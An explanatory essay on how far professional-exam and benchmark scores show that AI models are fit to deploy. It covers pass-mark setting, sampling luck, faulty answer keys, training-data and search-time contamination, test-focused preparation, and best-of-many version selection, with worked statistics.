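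The true-or-false format inflates middling scores. A candidate who knows 64% of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score 82%, since half the guesses will be right. One mistake also undermines the answer to a whole problem, because a client needs the entire situation assessed correctly. On the 2024 paper, o1 judged 34 of 40 statements correctly but got all four right in only five of the ten problems.

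Patent professionals also marked some of the explanations without knowing which model had written them. Most models could define novelty, which an invention lacks if a single earlier document discloses all its features, and could define obviousness as a separate concept. Many then confused the two when applying them to a case. Some did not allow for Easter when calculating a deadline, although the question mentioned it.

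All these models are old, so neither study shows what a system released in 2026 would score. Such failures can become outdated quickly. GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the written answers at Level III in an earlier CFA study, but Patel and colleagues measured 66.7% with a newer mock paper and a fixed August 2024 version of the model. The Polish result still matters for exam design because it shows that the score on one part can be a poor guide to the score on another.

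### How examiners choose a pass mark

Many licensing bodies use a procedure named after the American psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. A panel of experienced practitioners first agrees on a description of the borderline candidate, someone who is only just fit to practise. Each member then estimates, for every question, what share of borderline candidates would answer it correctly. Suppose one member estimates 90%, 60% and 45% for three questions. Her pass mark for a test of those three questions would be the average, 65%. Averaging over all the members and questions gives the pass mark for the paper, so an easier paper has a higher pass mark. Panels usually discuss and then revise their estimates, often after looking at how real candidates performed.

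The borderline candidate in this procedure is a person. A medical graduate who answers 60% of the questions correctly will mostly miss the hard ones, and the panel knows roughly what such a graduate can do on a ward. A model with the same score may miss questions that every panel member gave a borderline candidate a 95% chance of answering correctly. It might, for example, date the judgment on an appeal before the appeal itself, which no Polish lawyer close to passing would do. The total score cannot distinguish the graduate from the model, so the panel's judgement that 60% is good enough does not automatically apply to the model.

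An examiner could deal with this by identifying questions that no safe practitioner gets wrong and failing any candidate who misses one. The Polish rule about fundamental errors works this way. The panel would also have to reconsider how many ordinary mistakes it can accept from a product that goes straight to patients without a residency.

### Averages and separate hurdles

Examiners can let strengths offset weaknesses by adding or averaging the marks, or they can require a pass in every part. In Poland, GPT-4.1 earned 74 marks out of 100 in the knowledge test and 37 out of 100 for its judgment. It would have passed with 55.5% under a rule that averaged the two parts and required 50%, but failed under a rule that required 50% in each part.

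On CFA Level III, a model can pass on its average score despite doing very badly on one topic. Patel and colleagues count a model as passing if the mean of its multiple-choice and written scores is at least 63%. GPT-5 passed comfortably, but it answered only three of the twelve multiple-choice questions on performance measurement correctly, when random guessing among the three options would have got four right on average. Twelve questions are too few to establish how well GPT-5 handles the subject, but an investment firm that wants help with performance measurement should not rely much on the overall pass.

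For Levels I and II, Patel and colleagues require both a minimum overall mark and a minimum mark in every topic. At Level II, these are 60% overall and 50% in each topic. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 each passed Level II with about 86% overall, although each missed 11 of the 24 ethics questions and scored 54% in that topic. Under the Level I topic minimum of 60%, both would have failed on ethics alone.

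Setting a separate hurdle for each topic can fail capable candidates by chance, because each topic usually contains few questions. Suppose a candidate could correctly answer 60% of all possible questions in a topic and needs at least six right out of twelve to pass. That candidate will fail by chance about 16% of the time. With ten such topics, the candidate would miss at least one hurdle in about 82% of sittings, despite being above the minimum in all of them. Hurdles should therefore either contain many questions each or be limited to a few topics where failure would be serious. The USMLE avoids much of the problem by letting strong topics offset weak ones within a Step, while requiring a pass in each Step.

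*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) applies a much stricter rule. In each of its 333 clinician-written simulated consultations, a model must question a patient played by a second model, order tests and record a diagnosis. It succeeds only if it gives the right diagnosis, takes all the required actions, respects limits on how it carries them out, and asks about every essential topic. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but met all the requirements in only 29.4%. It did worst on the required actions, completing them in 44.1% of cases. GPT-5.3-codex gave the right diagnosis in 84.4% of cases and met all the requirements in 3.6%.

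A model can get most things right and still score low under such a rule. The typical case has five required actions. If a model completed each one independently 85% of the time, it would complete all five in about 44% of cases, close to Claude Opus 5's score. Competent doctors may disagree about which tests a patient needs, so before treating 29.4% as a fail, an examiner would want to know how often good doctors meet every requirement in the same cases. Even so, the diagnosis score alone would not have shown that required steps were missing from more than half the consultations.

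### Faulty answer keys and unreliable marking

A score also depends on the official answers being right. Patel and colleagues reproduce a Level I question about a theorem by the economists Modigliani and Miller, whose first proposition holds that borrowing does not change a company's total value. The official answer is that shareholders demand a higher return as borrowing rises. GPT-5 chose the option that any increase in the cost of equity must exactly offset the greater use of cheaper debt, and explained that the official answer belongs to the theorem's second proposition, where textbooks usually put it too. The official answer may be defensible, but a finance lecturer could reasonably have given GPT-5 the mark.

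Much larger errors can remain after careful preparation. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs it, published a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

Errors in the answer key mostly lower the scores of strong candidates. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a candidate who answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a candidate who is guessing loses nothing on average. A score of 97% would be suspicious, because the candidate must have matched some of the wrong answers and might have learned the key.

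Models can help to find such errors. Nananukul and Kejriwal took the questions that all twelve of their main models missed, and flagged for closer inspection those where at least eight models gave the same unofficial answer. Such agreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, since the models may share a misconception. Correcting only the questions that strong models fail is also risky, because it removes errors that lowered the scores and leaves in any that raised them.

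Marks for written answers also depend on the marker's judgement. Shetty and colleagues had a certified CFA grader mark all 989 written answers from their 23 models, and compared the marks with GPT-4.1's. The two gave the same mark on about 70% of the questions. On average the human gave 5.6 points more, which could lift a borderline candidate above the pass mark. Asking more questions does not correct for a marker who is consistently harsh or lenient.

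### How luck produces a pass

Even with a perfect answer key, an exam paper contains only a sample of the possible questions. A candidate's true accuracy is the share of all possible questions it would answer correctly, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose the pass mark is 60% and the candidate's true accuracy is 55%, so it should fail. On a paper of 100 independently drawn questions, it still has about an 18% chance of passing, the same as the chance of getting at least 60 heads from 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 55% of the time.

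Longer papers reduce the risk. They also protect a candidate whose true accuracy is 65% and who ought to pass:

| Questions on the paper | Candidate at 55% passes | Candidate at 65% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 19% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% |
| 300 | 5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The standard error of a score, or its typical error, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of questions. For the candidate at 55%, it is about five percentage points with 100 questions and three with 300. Papers built from cases give less protection against a false pass than their length suggests, because a candidate who misreads a case may get several of its questions wrong together. A Level II mock paper, for example, has 88 questions but only 22 cases.

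Repeated attempts undo much of the benefit. With three independent attempts at the 100-question paper, the candidate at 55% has about a 45% chance of passing at least once. Longer papers reduce this risk. On a 300-question paper, the same candidate would have about a 17% chance of passing at least once in the four attempts that the USMLE allows.

Developers can easily test a model many times. Rerunning an unchanged model on the same questions does little to raise its chance of passing if its answers barely vary, but a developer can also change the instructions or settings and report the best result. Shetty and colleagues tried 69 combinations of model and instructions. If 69 candidates with a true accuracy of 55% each took a 100-question exam, about 13 would pass by luck. The leading models in that study scored too far above the pass mark for luck to explain their results. To judge a model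 that barely passed, an examiner would need to know how many other versions had failed.

Detecting rare, serious failures takes far more questions. Suppose testers present a chest-pain program with 300 simulated heart attacks and it sends every patient to hospital. The program might still fail in 1% of such cases, because a program with that failure rate would get through 300 cases without an error about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The result therefore rules out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand with the same confidence, the testers would need about 3,000 cases without an error. No professional examination for people is that long, and examiners rely on training and supervision to reveal rare failures.

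An average score also doesn't show whether a system is consistent. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are random, it will get eight answers in a row right only 43% of the time. That matters when a task has eight steps or eight patients ask the same question. Another system with the same average might always fail the same tenth of the questions and always get the rest right. Examiners can distinguish the two systems only by repeating the questions. When Khera and colleagues repeated a single four-part patent question with small models, at a setting that allowed some randomness, they got five different patterns of true and false answers.

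### What a second stage adds

The chance of passing two stages is the chance of passing the first multiplied by the chance of passing the second after having passed the first. If the candidate at 55% sits two unrelated 100-question papers, each with a pass mark of 60%, its chance of passing both is 18% of 18%, or about 3%, slightly lower than the 5% for a single 300-question paper. Adding the second stage also fails more candidates who deserve to pass. The candidate at 65% fails about 24% of the time, compared with 13% for a single 100-question paper.

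The calculation changes if whatever helped the candidate through the first stage also helps it through the second, as it might if the two papers share questions. In the extreme case, every candidate that passes the first stage also passes the second, and the chance of a false pass stays at 18%. Real examinations fall between this case and full independence. If half of the candidates that falsely passed the first stage also passed the second, the chance would be 9%.

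Some false passes come from gaps in the exam rather than luck. A medical program might calculate children's doses badly but face two stages that cover only adults. If its true accuracy on those questions is 90%, it will pass both stages almost every time, and longer papers of the same kind will only make a pass more certain. A stage that included children would be far more useful than a third paper about adults. Stages add most when they test different parts of the work in different ways, as in Poland, where the written judgment followed the knowledge test.

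The result of even a well-chosen stage depends on who marks it. Karp and colleagues gave GPT-4o the three failed Polish judgments, along with the official marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave GPT-4.1 88 marks out of 100, Claude 90 and Bielik 85. For the use of legal provisions, it gave each model 28 marks out of 30, where the human examiners had given none. With GPT-4o as the examiner, all three models would have cleared the 50-mark threshold for the written stage.

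## Questions the model has already seen

The calculations about luck in the previous section assumed that the candidate had not seen any of the questions before. This is the second premise of the argument for deployment. It is hard to check for a language model because developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes examination papers, answer keys and students' discussions of both.

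Contamination can go unnoticed, whether the questions were in the training text or the model found them through a search during the test. The developer may not know that the training text contains the questions, and an outside examiner usually cannot inspect that text.

### How much a leak adds to the score

Let c be the share of the questions that the model has seen, m its score on those questions, and a its score on questions it has not seen, which is its true ability. Then:

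observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·a

Suppose a candidate can answer 50% of all possible questions and the pass mark is 60%. If it has already seen a fifth of the paper and answers all of that fifth correctly, its expected score is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%, which is a pass. On a 100-question paper, it would pass about 54% of the time, compared with about 3% if it had seen none of the questions.

A leak raises a model's score by c·(m − a), where c is the share of questions leaked, m is the model's accuracy on questions it has seen, and a is its accuracy on questions it hasn't. Weak models therefore gain most. If a fifth of the questions leak and the model answers all of them correctly, a model that would have scored 50% gains ten points, while one that would have scored 90% gains two.

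A model that has seen a question can still get it wrong. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 ordinary exercises plus three copies of six complete mathematics and science benchmarks. It then averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for the same model trained on 15,000 ordinary exercises and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million. The leaked questions therefore raised the score less than extensive ordinary practice did, but required far less training.

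### Forms of contamination

Consider an examination question about a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs an antibiotic, with five antibiotics to choose from. It could leak in several forms:

- An exact copy: someone uploads the paper, and the question and its answer enter the training text word for word.
- A paraphrase or translation: the man becomes a woman of sixty, or the question appears in Polish, but anyone who can answer the copy can answer the original.
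- An answer without its question: the training text contains the solution but not the question as the examiner asks it. A bare "17: C" helps little, while a worked solution may help a lot.
- Related discussion: candidates complain on a forum that the warfarin question was unfair, and mention which drug they should have avoided.
- A search result: the training text is clean, but the model has a search engine and finds the question in an online question bank during the test.

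*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies of test questions does not end contamination. Paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain and still hint at the answer.

The boundary between a leak and ordinary study is blurry. A pharmacology textbook also gives the answer to the warfarin question, and a student who learned it there has done nothing wrong. But the textbook, unlike the leak, also covers hundreds of other drug combinations that the examiner might have asked about. A correct answer learned from the leak is almost no evidence of knowledge of the rest of the subject.

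### Searching the training text

Anyone with access to the training text can search it for copies of the test questions, usually by splitting each question into short strings, such as runs of 13 words, and looking for matches. The developer then deletes the matching passages or reports separate scores for questions with and without a match. This method finds exact copies but misses almost all reworded ones.

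Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much it misses. They used Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They converted the test questions and about 260 gigabytes of training text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar content. A language model then judged whether the closest matches set the same task as the test question or a broader task that included it.

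The search found an equivalent for every exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of basic programming, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks. No single standard filter would have removed more than 6.5% of these matches, and all the filters together would have removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and under 1% of the MBPP matches. Olmo's developers had already filtered the data once, so some of the matches were copies that such filters tend to miss. The filters would probably remove a larger share from raw text. The MBPP figure is also less worrying than it sounds. One exercise, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers do all the time.

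Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on reworded copies of benchmark problems raises scores. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Its score on that half rose from 66% to about 86%, and its score on the half it had not seen rose by the same amount. Its score on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, close to guessing. This is only weak evidence that the improvement was limited to MuSR, because the puzzles were so hard for the model that a broader improvement was unlikely to show.

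They then tried a level of contamination closer to what they had found in real training data, putting four reworded copies of each seen problem among 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the uncontaminated version getting worse during training. This level of contamination may also be less realistic than it looks, because copies of problems from this one benchmark made up 5% of the examples.

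In these results, a leak also raised the score on other questions from the same benchmark. The formula assumes that a leak helps only with the leaked questions, so with this wider effect *a* would no longer measure ability on the wider subject.

### Testing a model whose training text is secret

Most commercial developers don't release their training text, so outsiders have to look for traces of it in what the model writes. They can give the model the beginning of a question and ask for the rest. If it completes the question word for word, and the wording is too specific to guess, the question was almost certainly in its training text.

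OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a related automated test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real faults from twelve public software projects. The model receives a report of the fault and the code from before it was fixed, and hidden tests check the repair the model writes. The original repairs are also public, so the answers can enter the training data even if nobody copies the benchmark.

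OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Other models graded how much specific detail the answers contained and checked that GPT-5 had not supplied it. All three models questioned reproduced the original repair or details of the fault report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number. When GPT-5.2 was given a hint that a login function should not query the database if the username is missing, it produced a repair that also covered a missing password, as the original repair had.

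GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the fault report did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. If memory explained all 31 successes, it would have added about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score on the 500 tasks. OpenAI gives no estimate of the total inflation.

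The audit also found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently. These faults make contamination more damaging, because many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair, and a model that has seen that repair can pass where a capable programmer would fail. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which no model could recite a complete repair. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the successor's tasks were broken for reasons other than contamination.

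A model that cannot recite a question may still have learned from it, so a completion test can show that a leak happened but cannot rule one out. Oren and colleagues, in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023), devised a test that needs no recitation. It relies on the fact that the order of the questions in many benchmarks is arbitrary. The procedure has three steps:

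1. Calculate how probable the model finds the whole file of questions in its published order.
2. Shuffle the questions many times, and calculate the same probability for each shuffled version.
3. Compare them. A model that has never met the file should have no preference for the published order. If that order is more probable than all of 999 shuffled ones, the chance of such a result without contamination is one in a thousand.

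The test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion weights and on files that appeared only a few times in the training text. Oren and colleagues found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to small open models and flagged four multilingual test sets for versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) used it on models before and after their final training to find out when the questions had entered.

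The ordering test misses paraphrases, single leaked questions and files the developer shuffled before training. It can raise a false alarm if the published order follows a pattern, such as easy questions first. It also requires the probabilities the model assigns to text, which many commercial providers do not release. A positive result does not show how much the leak raised the score.

### Old questions against new ones

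Examiners can avoid these difficulties by looking only at scores. Every model has a training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. If a model does much better on questions published before that date than on later ones, it may have seen the earlier ones. Such a drop can have other causes. GPT-4.1's lower score on the new Polish procurement paper looks like contamination, but a harder paper and a search system tuned on the old ones could also explain it. The cutoff can also mislead, because developers may add newer material in later training.

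Writing new questions to match an old test removes most of the doubt about whether the two are equally difficult. In the best-known example, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote to match GSM8k, a popular public benchmark of school arithmetic. When annotators saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. Other annotators solved about four problems in fifteen minutes from either set.

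Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, with consistent drops in the Phi and Mistral families. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8k also tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had learned some arithmetic in addition to memorising some answers.

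A twin has a weakness that Zhang and colleagues' design could not reveal. In the MuSR experiment, reworded copies raised scores equally, by about 20 points, on seen and unseen problems, so comparing the two halves would have shown no gap. A twin written in the same style as the original would probably not reveal such a gain either, for the same reason. It shows whether a model has memorised particular questions, but not whether preparation has made it good at one style of question.

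Contamination can also mislead people who develop training methods. Some researchers had reported that models got better at mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that these gains appeared mainly in the Qwen2.5 models on a few well-known test sets, and seldom in other models such as Llama. It found that Qwen2.5's original training data probably included those test sets, which makes conclusions about the method unreliable. A model that already holds the answers may start producing them after almost any further training. To avoid this problem, the study used a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have seen before.

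### Answers found during the test

Keeping examination questions out of the training data gives no protection if the model can search the web during the examination. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with six medical benchmarks. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches, opens pages and reasons over many steps, and whose full search record they could inspect. They used another language model to flag pages that gave away the answer, and checked a sample of its decisions by hand.

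The leak was largest on MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance examinations. The agent found the answers to 507 of the 2,089 questions, or about a quarter, and got about 95% of those right. It scored about 85% on the rest and 87% overall. If the two groups were equally difficult, the leaked answers added about two and a half of the 15 points the agent gained on this benchmark from web access. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than finding the answer key, although the detector may have missed pages that hinted at the answer.

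Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at four percentage points, on 149 hard questions from a benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on those where its search results contained no suspicious web address. But it found explicit answers to only three questions, which can account for at most two of the four points. The rest may reflect which questions led it to suspicious addresses. On two other benchmarks, the agent did worse on the questions with suspicious addresses.

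Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 questions of MedQA, a public set drawn from the USMLE. It scored 99% with search and 97% without. As the formula predicts, even a large leak adds little to the score of a model that would have answered correctly anyway. Leaked answers may also have raised the 97%, since the model may have seen the same pages in training.

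If a medical assistant will have web access in the clinic, an examination without it would test a different product. That is a good reason to allow searching, but the assistant should not be able to find the examination's answers online. It may look up a drug interaction for a real patient, but no web page will contain that patient's case with the right option marked. Restricting the search to respectable sources is not enough on its own. Valyu Deep Research, which seems to rely on curated sources such as the PubMed database of medical papers, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but it found them for 78% of the questions in a benchmark made from PubMed papers.

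### When a leak makes little difference

The strongest models of 2024 scored little or no lower on GSM1k than on the old problems. Zhang and colleagues considered whether the models' developers had filtered the training text better, but thought it more likely that these models could do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the old problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and its developer had no obvious reason to filter the training text for only its largest model.

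Models can also forget what they learned from leaked questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and planted benchmark questions in the training text between 4 and 144 times. A model of 1.6 billion weights, trained on a modest amount of text for its size, scored 52% on unseen questions, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those it had seen 144 times.

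The outcome changed when the team planted the questions early in a much longer run. After enough further training on clean text, a smaller model had no measurable advantage, even on questions it had seen 144 times. Most recent models, like the one in the longer run, train on large amounts of text for their size. The team also planted four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Its scores rose by an average of 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the next 13% of the remaining training, leaving about two points.

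Forgetting takes time, though, and a leak shortly before release leaves no time for it. Verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test, a set of logic puzzles, entered the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages, an error its developers have since corrected. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for questions that recurred throughout training, as the questions of a popular benchmark are likely to do. The models in OpenAI's audit could still recite repairs, even though they were among the leading models of their time.

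Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain most of what strong models can do, but it can easily explain how a weak model reached a pass mark. The best score on the public USMLE questions is 94.7%. To score that high, a candidate whose true ability was just below 60% would have to see about 87% of the questions and answer all of those correctly. It would be extraordinary for someone to steal that much of a secret exam, but a model may have seen every question in a public set that has been online for years, so the examiner needs new questions to rule out contamination.

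### Leaked questions in human examinations

Human candidates also obtain exam questions that are still in use. On 31 January 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had invalidated the scores of a group of examinees because of unusual results associated with Nepal. According to court documents described in The Hospitalist (2024), analysts compared test centres after anonymous tips and found that examinees at Nepal's only centre had averaged 240 on Step 1 in 2022. No other centre, out of more than 400 worldwide, averaged above 227.

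The examinees in Nepal had also answered unusually fast, and many shared the same wrong answers. A long run of identical mistakes suggests a common source, since knowledge of medicine would explain agreement only on the right answers. The number of examinees rose just before new questions were due to replace the old ones. Investigators found online groups that collected live questions, and posts advising candidates to use all their time to avoid suspicion.

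The USMLE program questioned the passing results of 832 people and required them to take a new examination to validate their scores. One of them, Latika Giri, sued for discrimination. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to restore the scores while the suit was pending, and in January 2025 dismissed the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025).

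Some of these signs would be harder to interpret with models. A fast answer is little evidence that a model has seen the question before when every answer takes seconds, and several models may give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same web pages. Retesting works more easily with models, provided the examiner has kept some questions secret. Whether the candidate is a person or a model, the examiner can stop trusting a score without proving that anyone cheated, because the certificate depends on what the score shows and not on the candidate's honesty.

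Staging did not always protect the USMLE. Of the 832 examinees, 202 had questionable scores on two Steps and 12 on all three. Anyone who can obtain the questions for one stage may be able to obtain them for the next, in which case false passes at different stages are far from independent.

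## Preparation aimed at the examination

Some of the examinees in Nepal appear to have obtained live questions, but most people who study for an examination never see its questions beforehand. They work through old papers, learn which topics come up and practise the format. Preparation here means training or tuning aimed at an examination without using its actual questions. It lies between learning the work and contamination. A student who reads pharmacology because she will prescribe drugs is learning the work. If she does 2,000 multiple-choice exercises on drug interactions because the examination always includes several, she is preparing. If she buys the paper in advance and sees the questions, that is contamination.

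The third premise of the argument for deployment is that the candidate prepared for the work and not only for the examination. Preparing for the examination is within the rules, and some of that preparation also teaches the candidate to do the work.

### Gains that disappear on a second test

The American psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to track. One of his examples of this principle, now called Campbell's law, was school tests. He thought they could indicate achievement well under ordinary teaching but would lose that value once scores became the goal of teaching.

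In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, a specialist in educational testing, and his colleagues looked for this effect in a large American school district that had used one commercial test for years and then switched to another. Third-graders' average mathematics score fell by about half a school year at the switch and returned to its old level within four years. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of pupils, who scored about half a school year lower than earlier pupils had when it was the district's official test. Commercial tests of the time often repeated questions from year to year, so familiarity with particular questions may explain some of the gain.

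In a second case, Kentucky in the 1990s rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz and Barron (1998) compared these results with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that schools had little reason to prepare for. Fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years on the state test but hardly moved on the federal test. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a pupil's score and the average.) In mathematics both scores rose, but the state score rose about four times as much. Kentucky's pupils had therefore learned some mathematics, though far less than the state results suggested. The two tests do not cover exactly the same material, which could account for part of the difference.

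### How an honest score outruns competence

An examination draws on part of a field, and candidates can often work out which part. Let w be the share of the field that the examination predictably covers. Suppose preparation raises a candidate's accuracy by g percentage points in that part and by h points in the rest. Then:

rise in score = g

rise in competence = w·g + (1 − w)·h

inflation = (1 − w)·(g − h)

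Suppose a field has ten equally important topics, and the examination covers the same four every year. A student who answers 60% of questions correctly in every topic stops revising the other six. Her accuracy rises to 90% in the four examined topics and falls to 50% in the rest. Her examination score therefore rises by 30 points, from 60% to 90%, but her accuracy over the whole field rises only from 60% to 66%, so 24 of the 30 points are inflation. She has not cheated, and every answer she gives reflects something she knows.

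Predictability also helps people who sell preparation. The China Media Project reports that online sellers of mock papers for the gaokao, China's university entrance examination, claimed they could use AI to forecast up to 80% of the questions. A member of a national examination committee called this a marketing gimmick and said that the gaokao "follows certain patterns". If he is right, the sellers had neither leaked questions nor special forecasting ability, but buyers could still benefit from studying the patterns.

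### What coaching adds

Commercial coaching usually raises scores less than advertised. The best-studied case is the SAT, which many American universities use for admissions. Powers and Rock (1999) compared coached and uncoached students who took the test twice. Coaching added about 8 points to the verbal score and 18 to the mathematics score, each on a scale from 200 to 800. A 2009 review by Derek Briggs put the combined effect at about 30 points. Coaching companies had advertised gains of 100 points or more. Students tend to improve on a second attempt even without a course, so comparing scores before and after a course overstates its effect.

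The evidence that commercial courses raise scores on medical examinations is weaker still. McGaghie, Downing and Kubilius reviewed it in 2004 and found little sound research showing a gain.

These modest effects seem to conflict with the inflation in Kentucky. One likely reason for the difference is that an SAT course lasts weeks, while schools can reorganise years of teaching around a test. Human candidates also get tired, forget, and have to pay for each hour of tuition. A developer is much less limited and can train a model on a million exercises in one format, then rerun the training if the result is disappointing. The small effect of coaching on teenagers therefore gives little reassurance about models.

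### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt measured how much preparation can distort comparisons between models. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training, and they do not regard it as misconduct. For example, a developer might add many multiple-choice questions to the training text because most benchmarks consist of them.

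Researchers tested more than fifty openly available models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark. Among models that had used the same amount of computation in their main training, those released from November 2023 onward scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and about 17 higher on GSM8K than those released earlier. Developers seemed to have learned to get more ability out of the same computation.

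The team then gave every model, old and new, the same additional training on the task. For MMLU this meant a large set of other multiple-choice questions, and for GSM8K a large set of worked arithmetic solutions. The models still differed in size and in their earlier training data. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

The newer models' advantage on these tests probably came largely from earlier practice. The extra training might have been so heavy that it erased every difference, including real ones, but models that had used more computation still scored higher afterwards.

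Following this procedure, examiners could compare candidates without forbidding preparation by giving all of them the same course before the test. This would show researchers which model has the better foundation. A hospital, however, will use the model as sold, so if the newer model handles arithmetic better, the hospital benefits whatever the source of the improvement. It needs to know whether the practice also improved dose calculations that nobody set as exercises.

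### Practice environments that resemble the benchmark

Much recent preparation uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Developers build training environments, each with a task, some tools and an automatic marker. Benchmarks for agents have the same three parts, so an environment can closely imitate a benchmark without copying any of its questions.

SWE-Gym, a 2024 collection by Pan, Wang and colleagues, contains 2,438 tasks in the format of SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes. To avoid contamination, the team took the tasks from projects that SWE-bench does not use. Training on successful attempts at these tasks raised models' results on versions of SWE-bench by up to 19 percentage points. Repairing faults in real software is close to what programmers do, so some of this gain is presumably useful skill. Some may also come from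 learning how SWE-bench words its fault reports or what its tests tend to check, and we cannot tell from the benchmark score how much came from each.

Secret questions would not separate them either. In the 2026 experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, practice on reworded story problems raised the model's score just as much on unseen problems from the same benchmark. Keeping questions secret therefore protects the second premise much more than the third.

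### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer can also raise a score by testing several versions of a model and submitting the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having visitors compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test versions privately and publish only the result they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, and the copies received ratings 17 points apart.

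Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces a gain even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose N versions have the same true ability, and each score differs from it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Call the largest of the N errors M. For any positive number t:

1. e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)], because the exponential curve bends upwards.
2. E[e^(tM)] ≤ N·e^(t²σ²/2), because the exponential of the largest error is no greater than the sum of the exponentials of all N errors, and each of these averages e^(t²σ²/2).
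3. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, which gives E[M] ≤ σ√(2 ln N).

The highest score among N equally good versions exceeds their true ability by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average, where σ is the standard deviation of each score. For example, 27 versions of a medical product might each be able to answer 55% of all possible questions and sit a 100-question paper with a pass mark of 60%. Here σ is about 5 percentage points, so the expected gain is at most 5 × √(2 ln 27), or about 12.8 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the gain is about 10 points, and the highest score would be about 65% on average, enough to pass. On a 1,000-question paper the gain shrinks to about 3 points, and even the highest-scoring version would usually fail. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, which reduces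 the gain further.

Developers make several versions because they expect some to be better. If the versions' true abilities vary with standard deviation τ, and luck varies their scores with standard deviation σ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the top scorer's lead over the group average reflects real ability. When τ and σ are equal, about half of the lead disappears on a new test.

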